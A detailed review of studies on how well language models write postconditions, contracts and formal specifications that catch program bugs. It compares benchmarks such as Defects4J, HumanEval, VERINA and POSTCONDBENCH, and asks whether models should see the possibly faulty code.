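Endres and colleagues report sound postconditions for up to 96% of problems and rejection of up to 81% of faulty programs, but no single prompt achieved both. The 96% figure counts every problem for which at least one of ten postconditions was sound, and a user without a reference program can't easily tell which one that is.

Adding the correct implementation to the prompt made no significant difference to soundness, so a detailed comment was about as useful to the models as the code. The kind of condition mattered much more for catching faults. The 900 postconditions examined by hand, all from the simple prompt, most often checked the result's type, such as whether it was a whole number. Postconditions with a type check rejected only 14% of natural mistakes on average. Those with an equation for part of the result rejected 82%, but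 only about one in six postconditions had such an equation.

### Sixty-four bugs in Java projects

Defects4J is a collection of 835 real bugs from 17 Java projects. Each comes with the faulty code, the developers' fix and tests that trigger the bug. Endres and colleagues could use 525 of the bugs, whose fixes changed 840 functions. They used the simple prompt to have GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, write ten postconditions per function from the comments and some surrounding code, and another ten with the faulty function body added. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the faulty version.

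The two models together caught 64 of the 525 bugs (12.2%) in 40 attempts per function, counting both prompts. The best single setting was GPT-4 when shown the faulty code, which caught 47 bugs (9%). GPT-4 caught 35 without seeing that code.

The experiment's tests already contained an input that triggers each bug, and the fixed version of the code was available to filter out unsound postconditions. A developer with only the faulty code would have neither such an input nor the fixed version. In the best setting, 73% of single postconditions compiled and 39% were sound, so nearly half of those that compiled would have failed on correct code.

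One of the 64 bugs, Math-9, was in the geometry code of Apache Commons Math. The method `revert` takes a line in space and returns the same line pointing the other way. Its comment promises only "a new line with reversed direction", and its main step is this:

```java
final Line reverted = new Line(zero, zero.subtract(direction));
```

Here `zero` is a point on the line. The code subtracts the direction from that point to get a second point, and builds the new line from the two. The new line's direction then depends on the difference between two positions, which loses precision. A double-precision floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits. If the coordinates are in the millions, their size takes up about six of those digits, leaving only about ten for the direction. The users' bug report also mentions about ten digits and notes that the error becomes a problem far from the origin.

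GPT-4 wrote several postconditions that caught the bug. One requires the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old:

```java
assert this.direction.negate().equals(returnValue.direction);
```

Another uses the dot product, a way of multiplying two vectors that gives a single number. If *d* is the old direction and *d′* the new one, then *d′* = −*d* implies

d · d′ = −|d|²

On an input that triggers the bug, the rounding error makes both conditions false. Neither condition appears in the comment or the code. GPT-4 derived them by combining the word "reversed" with general knowledge of vectors and the project's existing methods, such as `dotProduct`, even though its prompt contained the faulty code. However, because the conditions require exact equality, a repair accurate to 15 digits could still violate them, even though it would satisfy most users.

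For a bug in another library, Apache Commons CLI, the comment gave GPT-4 enough information to write a specification that caught it. The comment described one parameter as the number of characters per line, and GPT-4 required that no output line exceed that number. The faulty code indented later lines without allowing for the indent, so they ran over the limit.

### Comparison with Daikon and TOGA

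Endres and colleagues also compared nl2postcond with TOGA, a neural tool that predicts the expected outcome of a given test. The two tools caught 101 bugs between them, 59 by nl2postcond alone, 37 by TOGA alone and five by both. The comparison was uneven because TOGA relied on automatically generated tests, and for 52 of the 64 bugs nl2postcond caught, none of those tests reached the fault. TOGA did better on bugs that involve a wrong or missing error message, which were outside nl2postcond's scope.

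Daikon had a harder task because the researchers ran it on the faulty code for each of the 101 bugs, using only tests that don't trigger the bug. This is like learning the rules of `withdraw` from ordinary withdrawals, where a rule that holds in harmless runs may fail later on a harmful one. Daikon inferred postconditions for 78 of the bugs. A postcondition separated the faulty code from the fixed code in only three cases, and in two of those it was unsound. One of the unsound postconditions required a result close to either 1.00002 or 1.5, because the tests had produced no other values. The language model's postcondition for the same function required the result to be at least 0, which is sound and enough to catch the bug.

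This supports the earlier argument that rules inferred from faulty code seldom expose the fault. But the sample contained only bugs that nl2postcond or TOGA had already caught, so we can't tell from it how many of the other 424 bugs Daikon would have found.

### Why a verifier also needs preconditions

A program verifier doesn't need a test that triggers the bug, because it searches for such an input itself. But it searches all inputs, including ones the function's author never intended to support.

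Richter and Wehrheim give the example of a function that converts a time on the 24-hour clock into the angles of a clock's hands. Its programmer forgot to handle the hours from 12 onwards. When asked only for a postcondition, GPT-5 wrote one requiring every angle to be at least 0 and less than 360 degrees. This is enough to expose the bug on valid times. But the Python verifier CrossHair reported a failure at −1 hours, −1 minutes and −1 seconds, which is not a valid time. The correct program behaves the same way on that input, so the report would mislead a developer.

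Their method, NL2Contract (October 2025), asks the model for a contract, meaning preconditions and postconditions together. The model sees the function's name, parameters and comment, along with the relevant context from the file, but not the function's body. It then fills in a template. For the clock function, the result looks roughly like this:

```python
def compute_angles_contract(hours: int, minutes: int, seconds: int):
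    try:
        assert 0 <= hours < 24
        assert 0 <= minutes < 60
        assert 0 <= seconds < 60
    except AssertionError as e:
        raise ValueError("Precondition failed") from e
    result = compute_angles(hours, minutes, seconds)
    assert all(0 <= angle < 360 for angle in result)
    return result
```

An input that breaks a precondition leads to a `ValueError`, which doesn't count as a violation. An assertion error can reach the verifier only if the input satisfies the preconditions and the output breaks the postcondition. When GPT-5 wrote a contract of this kind, CrossHair reported the input (12, 0, 0), which triggers the real bug.

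Richter and Wehrheim call a contract sound if every input that satisfies the precondition is valid and the correct program's output for each of those inputs satisfies the postcondition. A sound contract can still miss bugs if its precondition is too narrow. If the contract above had required `hours < 12`, it would have been sound, but the verifier would never have tried (12, 0, 0) and would have missed the bug.

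They compared the two kinds of prompt on the 164 HumanEval problems, with these results for single specifications:

| Model | Sound on tests, postconditions only | Sound on tests, contracts | Sound under the verifier, postconditions only | Sound under the verifier, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 86.6% | 89.0% | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 80.5% | 13.4% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 73.6% | 11.5% | 66.7% |

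The tests don't reveal the missing preconditions because they contain only valid inputs. Between 76% and 82% of the postcondition-only specifications failed because they admitted invalid inputs, so the figures around 13% don't mean that the postconditions were mostly wrong. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied the right preconditions for both prompts, the contract prompt's lead shrank to about ten percentage points. "Sound under the verifier" means only that CrossHair found no counterexample within 60 seconds.

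Contracts also helped the verifier reject faulty programs. With GPT-5's sound contracts, CrossHair rejected 73% of the mutants, compared with 11% with postconditions alone. Still, only 30% of GPT-5's contracts were both sound and strong enough for CrossHair to reject every mutant of the program.

Richter and Wehrheim then tried the method on 31 bugs from people's solutions to introductory programming exercises. CrossHair found 14 of them with contracts from each of the three models, but only three to five with postconditions alone. Even with handwritten specifications, CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the bugs, so the inferred contracts came fairly close to the verifier's limit. The advantage disappeared when Pynguin, a tool that generates test inputs, replaced CrossHair. Contracts then found seven or eight bugs and postconditions six to nine, in part because Pynguin spent much of its time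 exploring the preconditions.

### When the comment and the code disagree

One alarm was about a program that the benchmark's creators had considered correct. The documentation of `approximate_sqrt` specifies a square root of *c* that is precise up to a margin `eps`. The models translated this as `abs(result * result - c) < eps`. For *c* = 2 and a margin of 0.25, the program returns 1.5, whose square differs from 2 by exactly 0.25, so the output violates the postcondition. The program guarantees only that the error is less than *or equal to* the margin. Richter and Wehrheim reported the inconsistency to the creators, who would have to decide whether the documentation or the code was wrong.

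When a comment and the code conflict in an older project, the comment is often wrong. Of the 29 conflicts that @tComment found, developers had resolved five by the time Tan and colleagues published their results, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. A new request to an AI system is less likely to be out of date than an old comment, though it may be as ambiguous as "remove duplicates".

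### What repeated feedback adds

All the specifications so far came from single attempts, even where the researchers collected ten of them. Le, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMIND*, let the model revise its work in a loop:

1. The model receives the function's code, its comment and the history of earlier attempts, and proposes an assertion.
2. The system runs the assertion on the tests and the mutants, and reports whether it passed every test and whether it rejected every mutant.
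3. The model revises the assertion or stops. The loop ends when a submitted assertion rejects a set share of the mutants, or when the attempts run out.

In the "greedy" version, every attempt is a submission, while the "exploratory" version lets the model try out partial ideas first and choose when to submit.

One EvalPlus problem asks for the greatest number in a list of positive integers that occurs at least as often as its own value, or −1 if there is none. For [2, 2, 3], the answer is 2. In a single attempt, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote an assertion requiring only that the result be −1 or a number from the list. With greedy feedback, the model added the conditions on frequency and size, but its assertion always began with "the result is −1, or", so a function that returned −1 every time would have passed. With exploratory feedback, the model dropped that pattern on its fifth attempt and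 allowed −1 only if no number in the list qualified.

Across EvalPlus, with a target of rejecting 90% of mutants, Llama 4 Scout's results were as follows:

| Method | Sound | Mutants rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| Up to 12 independent attempts | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Up to 12 attempts, greedy feedback | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Up to 12 attempts, exploratory feedback | 99.4% | 89.6% |

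Comparing feedback with independent sampling at equal numbers of attempts makes feedback look better than it is, because the model processes far more text per attempt when it receives feedback. Le and colleagues allowed up to 170 independent attempts, which used about as much text as one greedy feedback setting. The independent attempts caught 23.3 mutants per problem, compared with 24.7 for greedy feedback. Exploratory feedback caught as many as 30.9 but used more than twice as much text, and they did not test independent sampling with that much text.

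More specific feedback helped on the hardest problems. In 23 cases the model had used up its 12 attempts without reaching the target. The researchers then showed it a mutant that its assertion had failed to reject and allowed four more attempts. The average share of mutants rejected in these cases rose from 56% to 85%.

Le and colleagues also tested the loop on 384 faulty programming contest submissions, each paired with a correct one. The model wrote a postcondition for the correct program, and the method caught the bug if the faulty program violated that postcondition.

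| Method | Bugs caught, 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 16.2% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Greedy feedback | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| Exploratory feedback | 34.6% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

With ten attempts, the two kinds of feedback differ by only six bugs, which is too few to show that one is better. Exploration helps mainly when there are few attempts.

In one of these contest problems, a program must follow a chain of links from a starting point and report where it is after *K* steps. Ten independent attempts and ten greedy ones all missed the bug. With exploratory feedback, the model first required the answer to be a number between 1 and *N*, the number of points, then tightened this to require a point that some link leads to. This condition doesn't determine which point is right, but it caught the bug because the faulty program had returned a point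 that no link leads to.

The model in this experiment saw a correct program, which a user who doubts an AI system's code doesn't have. The result therefore applies most directly to regression testing, where developers want to know whether a later change breaks working code. For newly written code, the tests that guide the loop would have to come from the request rather than the code's own outputs.

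## How much of the intended behaviour do generated specifications capture?

A specification can satisfy an expert reviewer and still leave out half of the request. One task in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems, is to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny. The first line below is its main condition, and the second is a repaired version:

```
x in result ==>  (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
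x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The first line requires every value in the result to occur in both lists, and another condition forbids repeats. The researchers who collected the specification reviewed it by hand and gave it their top label, "strong". But the specification doesn't require the shared values to appear in the result, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Replacing `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("exactly when") adds the missing requirement.

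Lahiri found the flaw in 2024 using a test with the inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and the expected output [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool first runs the Dafny verifier to prove that the expected output satisfies the specification. It then alters the output, for example by dropping or inserting an element, and checks whether the proof now fails. The specification correctly rejected [6] but accepted [4] and [5]. Overall, it rejected 60% of the altered outputs. Measuring completeness this way requires good tests but no reference program or mutants.

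Lahiri applied the tool to 64 specifications from the same collection. The scores mostly agreed with the hand-made labels, but at least two other specifications labelled "strong" were weak. One, for finding the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be no smaller than any such difference, so 1,000 would pass as the answer for [1, 2]. The other, for removing one list's elements from another, used the same one-way implication as the shared-elements specification.

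### Specifications for code from real projects

MBPP tasks are short exercises, whereas *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested postconditions for 420 methods (functions within a larger program), half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. The methods average 30 lines. Each has a comment of more than 15 words and tests that run at least 90% of its lines.

Zhang and Zhai made mutants of each method by applying a fixed list of small edits, such as replacing a returned value with `None`, changing a comparison or deleting a call. They also had GPT-4o-mini introduce faults by rewriting a single line containing a condition, a loop header or a call. They discarded mutants that passed all the project's tests, since these might not be faulty, and mutants that crashed, because a crash ends the run before a postcondition can apply. About 24 mutants per method remained on average.

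A specification counts as sound here if it holds in every run of the project's tests, and as complete if it also rejects every mutant. Completeness is much stricter than the average share of mutants rejected that Endres and colleagues reported, because a specification that misses one mutant in 24 is not complete.

A perfect score is possible because GPT-5-mini or two human experts wrote a complete specification for every method in the benchmark. Zhang and Zhai ensured this by excluding 87 of the 297 Python methods and 24 of the 234 Java methods they had sampled. Many of the excluded methods had a main effect that a postcondition could not check, such as a log message or the work of a parallel process. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the code that is hardest to specify.

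The two strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had these results for single attempts:

| Input | GPT-5, sound | GPT-5, complete | Claude, sound | Claude, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 43.4% | 17.7% | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Code only | 49.3% | 29.0% | 64.5% | 23.4% |
| Comment and code | 52.0% | 29.8% | 65.0% | 23.7% |
| Average | 48.3% | 25.5% | 62.9% | 20.7% |

Claude wrote sound specifications more often than GPT-5, but fewer of its specifications were complete. Only a third of Claude's sound specifications were complete, compared with about half of GPT-5's. Three open models did far worse, averaging 11% to 21% sound specifications and 4% to 9% complete ones.

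The models got most of the useful detail from the code, and adding the comment made little difference. But the code in this benchmark is correct, so the comment-only row is the closest match for someone who doubts their code. In that row, the models wrote a complete specification for fewer than one method in five.

The strict definition explains only part of the low completeness. When Zhang and Zhai kept a tenth of the mutants, or two to three per method, 30% of Claude's attempts counted as complete. That is still less than half the share that were sound, so many of its sound specifications missed at least one of these few faults. Using all the mutants instead of 80% of them lowered the scores by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the results don't depend on a few unusual mutants.

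Longer methods were harder to specify. With code as the only input, Claude's specifications were complete for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines, 20.6% of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 7.6% of longer ones. Methods that depend on other parts of their project were also harder to specify than those that need only the standard library. Averaged over all models and inputs, completeness was 3.5% for dependent Python methods and 9.0% for standalone ones. The figures for Java were 18.8% and 31.6%.

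### Why some conditions reject correct code

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 unsound specifications from GPT-5 and Claude. In 54% of them, the model misused the specification language. For example, in JML, a notation for Java specifications, `\old(...)` gives the value an expression had before the method ran. The models sometimes applied it to a variable that exists only after the method has run.

In another 34%, the model had added a requirement that neither the comment nor the code supports. One comment said that a function removes repeated and trailing underscores from a name, but Claude's specification also banned underscores at the start. Another comment warned that a method which reads a number from binary data "doesn't handle signed values". Claude took this to mean that the result is never negative, but the method gives the sign no special treatment. The remaining 12% had mismatched brackets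 or read from a missing value without checking for it.

The soundness figures understate the models' understanding because a model can understand a request and still make notation errors. Zhang and Zhai tested this by adding a short specification-language guide to the prompt that included both comment and code. GPT-5's share of sound specifications rose from 52.0% to 76.7%, and Claude's from 65.0% to 81.4%. Completeness rose less, from 29.8% to 40.0% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 28.3% for Claude. The guide removed many false alarms, but about half of GPT-5's sound specifications and nearly two-thirds of Claude's were still incomplete.

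### What sound specifications leave out

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which a sound specification had accepted a mutant. In 78%, the specification did not constrain the returned value enough. In 16%, it left out a change that the method makes to a stored object. In the other 6%, the condition crashed on the mutant's output instead of reporting a violation.

The returned values weren't especially complicated. About a third of all the cases involved a simple value such as a single number. One function computes the straight-line distance between two points, and Claude's specification amounted to this:

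```python
assert isinstance(result, float)
assert result >= 0
assert (result == 0) == (x == y)
```

All three conditions are true of distances. But one mutant starts its running total at 1 instead of 0, so for the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) it returns √26, or about 5.1, instead of 5. That result is a positive decimal number and the points differ, so the specification accepts it. GPT-5 wrote a complete specification for the same function by adding the distance formula:

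result ≈ √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

This condition repeats the function's whole computation. For some tasks, such as finding shared elements, a complete specification can be much simpler than the code because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. For a formula, a complete specification may be no simpler than the code, and a model that looks for general properties will tend to write a weak specification.

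Some conditions only restate others. A method in jsoup, a Java library for web pages, reports whether any child of a page element is a block, such as a paragraph. Claude wrote that the result must be false if the element has no children, and that if the result is true, the element must have a child. These two conditions are logically equivalent, and a method that always returned false would satisfy both.

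### Higher scores on self-contained problems

Other researchers report much better results on tasks that don't depend on surrounding code. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 short tasks with reference specifications in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Two later systems used these tasks: VeriSpecGen (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*) and LeetProof (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*). *Verus-SpecGym* draws its 581 tasks from programming contests. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) adapts 40 tasks from HumanEval.

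| Study | Best result | Model | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (LeetProof) | 97.4% of 188 tasks | GPT-5.2 | A proof that the specification is equivalent to the reference, or the researchers' judgement that it fits the description |
| Ye and colleagues (VeriSpecGen) | 86.6% of 189 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automatic scoring as sound and complete against VERINA's references and tests |
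| *Verus-SpecGym* | 77.8% of 581 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The right answer on every test of valid and invalid inputs and outputs |
| Zhang and Zhai | 40.0% of 420 methods | GPT-5, with a guide to the notation | No violation in the project's tests, and a violation for every mutant |
| Prasetya and colleagues | No model solved all 40 tasks | 24 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same answer as the reference on every test |

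These percentages can't be ranked against one another because the tasks, models, number of attempts and definition of success differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results allow a closer comparison between two of the benchmarks, which it attempted from a text description in a single try. It succeeded on 50.7% of VERINA's tasks but only 15.0% of Zhang and Zhai's methods. The prompts and notations still differed, and VERINA's prompt included two worked examples. But even with the code and a guide to the notation, Claude reached only 28.3% on the methods from real projects.

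Short solutions and unusually thorough descriptions make VERINA's tasks easier. Half of the solutions have nine lines of code or fewer. Some of the original descriptions were too short and ambiguous for writing a specification, so the benchmark's creators expanded them by hand to explain the purpose, inputs and outputs. The median description has 110 words, while the comments in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark average about 45. A high score on VERINA therefore shows that a model can formalise a request that someone has carefully clarified.

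### How VeriSpecGen and LeetProof revise a draft

Both systems also let the model revise its work many times. VeriSpecGen splits the description into individual requirements, writes tests for each one, and records which requirement each test checks. For example, one task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a tie rule that makes 2 a wrong answer for [1, 2]. If a draft specification accepts 2, the failed test is traced to the tie rule, and the model rewrites only that clause. When a draft passes every test, the model writes more tests meant to break it. The process can run for up to 25 rounds.

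Ye and colleagues measured what each part of VeriSpecGen contributes:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision after the model judges its own draft | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision after failed tests, not linked to requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the final attempts to break the draft | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

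The stronger model improved with any kind of feedback, but the smaller one got worse unless the feedback identified the requirement at fault. The expected outputs in these internal tests came from a program that a model had written from the same description. If that program is based on a misreading of the description, the tests will steer the specification towards the same misreading. This is less likely with VERINA's clear descriptions than with an ordinary request.

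LeetProof drafts a specification with about ten tests, then searches at random for a second output that the specification would also accept. In one example, the task is to decide whether an array could have come from rotating a sorted one. The draft required only that *if* the result is true, the array has this property, again using a one-way implication where it needed a two-way one. The search found that for [1, 2, 3], which has the property, the draft would also accept false. A function that always returned false would therefore have satisfied the draft.

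LeetProof's 97.4% includes several kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Tasks | Counted as matching the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 150 | yes |
| Different because the reference was faulty | 16 | yes |
| Different but acceptable precondition | 14 | yes |
| Defensible reading of an ambiguous description | 3 | yes |
| Stricter than the task requires | 2 | no |
| Wrong | 3 | no |

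A proof supports the result for 150 of the 188 tasks (80%). For the other 33 successes, Feng and colleagues judged their own system's output by hand. Their reasons are plausible, but VeriSpecGen's 86.6% comes from an automatic score, without human review to accept defensible differences. The gap between LeetProof's 97.4% and VeriSpecGen's 86.6% is therefore poor evidence that LeetProof writes better specifications.

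LeetProof's random search treats any second acceptable output as an error, which is right only if each input has exactly one correct answer. The two overly strict specifications had extra rules, such as a tie-breaker, to make the answer unique. In the three wrong specifications, the model had added a restriction that its own tests happened to satisfy, so the search couldn't reveal the mistake.

### Tests taken from competitors' attacks

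Verus-SpecGym takes its tests from hacks on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. In a hack, a competitor attacks another's solution by submitting an input that might make it fail. If Codeforces rejected the input as invalid, the benchmark requires the specification's precondition to reject it too. If the input was valid, the precondition must accept it, and the attacked program's output is used to test the postcondition. The postcondition must accept that output if Codeforces judged it correct and reject it otherwise.

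Many of the wrong outputs come from programs that had passed the official tests, so these outputs are more realistic than random changes to a correct answer. The problems have over 200 tests each on average, including the official ones. The models worked as agents with a budget of $2.50 per problem and could run the Verus verifier on three sample tests.

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and right outputs | Passes all tests |
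|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected. In one problem, a specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the task required pairs without one. Other specifications rejected valid answers or left out a guarantee about the input that a correct program relies on. Three open models passed all tests on only 21.5% to 25.5% of the problems, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

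GPT-5.3-Codex could usually solve the problems it failed to specify correctly. Of the 187 problems with a single right answer per input for which it wrote a faulty specification and also attempted the code, it solved 153 (82%) in Python.

A model's review of a specification is a poor substitute for tests like these. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, all of which compiled, it approved 49. The human reviewers of the shared-elements specification made a similar mistake. Reviewers can easily overlook a missing condition when they read only the ones that are present, but a concrete wrong output makes the omission obvious.

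Prasetya and colleagues also found that the choice of tests affects the result. Their 765 handwritten tests ran every branch of the reference programs but accepted some faulty specifications that about 3,000 automatically generated tests exposed. The team reworded its HumanEval tasks and added new details so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling a published answer. In 28 of the 40 tasks, the reference postcondition needed nested conditions of the form "for every *x* and every *y*", or an explicit loop. The models were better at preconditions than at postconditions. Wrong answers from the commercial models were often nearly right, and these models were slightly more likely than the open ones to reject correct outputs.

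The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, so current models would probably score higher. The lowest completeness figures, from Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, are the most likely to be out of date because they come from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

### Faults in the benchmarks' own specifications

As models' scores approach 100%, errors in the reference specifications matter more. Feng and colleagues ran LeetProof's random search on VERINA's reference specifications, without a language model, and found 13 faulty ones in nine minutes. The equivalence proofs brought the total to 16 of 189, or 8.5%, of which 12 were too weak and four were wrong. The search also found 18 problems among the 161 tasks of CLEVER, another Lean benchmark: 16 weak specifications, one possibly wrong specification and one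 bug in a reference program. VERINA's creators have corrected 15 of the 16 faulty specifications. CLEVER's creators acknowledged all 18 problems but had not released corrections when Feng and colleagues wrote.

At least two people had reviewed every VERINA task and checked that its reference specification rejected a set of wrong outputs (a median of 12 per task). Most of the remaining faults were omissions, as in the shared-elements example. Omissions are thus the typical weakness of carefully reviewed human specifications as well as generated ones, though they are less frequent in the human specifications than in those generated for real projects.

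These faulty references can raise or lower a score. A correct specification cannot be equivalent to a faulty reference, so a perfect system would score only about 91.5% on the original VERINA if scoring tested equivalence alone. A weak specification can also pass because the reference has the same weakness. VERINA's scoring combines proofs with tests, so the effect on VeriSpecGen's 86.6% is uncertain. But faulty references could account for more than half of the 13.4 points missing from that score, and a difference of a few points in this range is little evidence that one system is better than another.

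Scoring without a reference specification avoids this problem but depends on the tests being right. Three specifications in Lahiri's study failed the soundness check because the dataset's creators had copied the tests incorrectly. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

A test can also be stricter than the user's requirements. One function in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark may return the points closest to a given location in any order, but the project's test accepts only one order. A mutant that returned the same points in a different order failed the test and was counted as faulty. A specification that correctly allowed any order would have accepted the mutant and lost its mark for completeness. Zhang and Zhai found and removed two such mutants of this function. They checked only the methods for which GPT-5-mini's draft specification had fallen short, about a third of the benchmark, so there may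 be others.

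## Should the model see the code whose correctness is in doubt?

Someone who doubts a program can give the model both the request and the code, or only the request. The code helps with a proof but can also mislead the model, as a small C function shows. The request is to count the entries of an array that are greater than *k*, and the programmer has typed `>=` instead of `>`:

```c
int count_above(int n, int a[n], int k) {
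    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] >= k) count++;
    return count;
}
```

To prove anything useful about the result, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start of each pass through the loop. Here the invariant should be that `count` equals the number of entries greater than *k* among the first `i`. To write that, a model needs the variable names `count` and `i` and the fact that the program goes through the array in order. But the code that supplies these details also contains the `>=`, and if the model copies that operator into the specification, the verifier will accept the faulty program.

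The verifier's answer depends on which postcondition the model writes:

| Postcondition | Proof for the faulty code | Kind of specification |
|---|---|---|
| The result is the number of entries greater than *k* | fails | faithful |
| The result is the number of entries that are at least *k* | succeeds | misled |
| The result lies between 0 and *n* | succeeds | weak |
| The result is the number of entries less than *k* | fails | wrong |

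A faithful specification allows exactly the behaviour that the stated requirement allows. An unfaithful one can also make the proof fail, even when the program is correct, so a failed proof doesn't by itself show that the model understood the request.

### What seeing the code does to a model's answers

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether faulty code changes a model's view of what a program should do. They used Java methods from 24 open-source projects. A model saw the code, a test without its final check, and a correct assertion to complete the test, and had to say whether the assertion was right. The researchers also asked about correct assertions after planting a fault in the method. The right answer was still yes, but every model gave it less often:

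| Model | Correct assertions accepted, correct code | Correct assertions accepted, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

The first four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers added GPT-5-mini in a revised version. It did best on correct code, but its score dropped by 27 percentage points when the code had faults, the largest drop of any model. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference. The models also relied on names. When the researchers replaced the names in developers' tests with ones like `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

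These results concern assertions that someone else supplied. When the models wrote their own, the researchers gave them only correct code, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model given faulty code would repeat the fault in its assertion.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) examined that case in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty Python solutions that language models had written for three benchmarks and kept the hardest to detect for each task. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests from the task description, the faulty code or both. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

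When the models had the code as well as the description, the share of faults their tests detected fell by about 13 percentage points on average. That share was only about two points higher than with the code alone, so the models apparently made little use of the description once they had the code. When the faulty code came earlier in the same conversation, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% in a new conversation that contained only the description. Prompts to reason step by step, summarise the code or check the finished tests didn't close the gap.

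The tests based on the description alone were often less likely to run into the fault than the others, which suggests they detected more faults because their expected answers were right more often. On one benchmark, even when the researchers made the descriptions deliberately vague, these tests detected 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests based on both the description and the code.

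For this reason, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves the faulty program out of the prompt when a model supplies expected answers. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), which follows such tests through a project's later versions, points out that a test with a wrong expectation still passes on the faulty code and covers it. Researchers who measure only passes and coverage therefore credit the tool for that test.

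Showing the model the code can sometimes work better. In Endres and colleagues' Java experiment, GPT-4 caught more bugs when it saw the faulty code. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), models received an input that triggers a bug and had to supply the check. They detected bugs more reliably when they saw more of the surrounding code. A benchmark description covers the whole task, but without the surrounding code these models had little more than the test input. A model has to infer more from the code when the request gives less detail.

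A model can also notice a fault and still write it into the specification. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) gave 50 C programs with planted bugs to DeepSeek-R1 and read its reasoning. One program, meant to check whether a word is a palindrome, sets the right-hand position to the word's length instead of the length minus one, so it starts by comparing the first letter with the null character that ends every C string. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the bug but specified the program as written, reasoning that its task was to annotate the given code.

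Over three attempts per program, the model detected 110 of the 150 bugs. In every reasoning trace the researchers examined, it decided to describe the code as it stood. They then changed the prompt to say that the code might be buggy and that the specification should describe the intended behaviour. The new specifications were closer to the intent, though the study gives no count of how many were right.

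This prompt may have worked better than the warning to GPT-4o-mini because it also told the model which behaviour to describe, but the models and tasks differed too. Thirty of the 50 programs were well-known ones, such as binary search, so DeepSeek-R1 could often recognise their purpose without a written request.

### Formal specifications for 1,403 C programs

A proof needs more detail from the code than a test does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether to show the model the code on a larger scale, using 500 programming-contest problems with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs, all originally written by people. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote specifications in ACSL, a notation for C programs, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the programs satisfied them. The researchers switched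 off the models' thinking modes, so the results may understate what these models can do.

On the 500 correct programs, the number of successful proofs depended heavily on what the model had seen:

| Model | Request and code | Request and function signature | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 52 (10.4%) | 183 (36.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 41 (8.2%) | 74 (14.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 (15.6%) | 46 (9.2%) | 84 (16.8%) |

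A function signature gives the function's name and the types of its inputs and output. Given only that and the request, the three models together produced 5 proofs in 1,179 attempts on programs with loops. A model that can't see a loop can't write its invariant, so the proof can fail even if the postcondition is perfect. The failures therefore don't show that the models misunderstood the requests.

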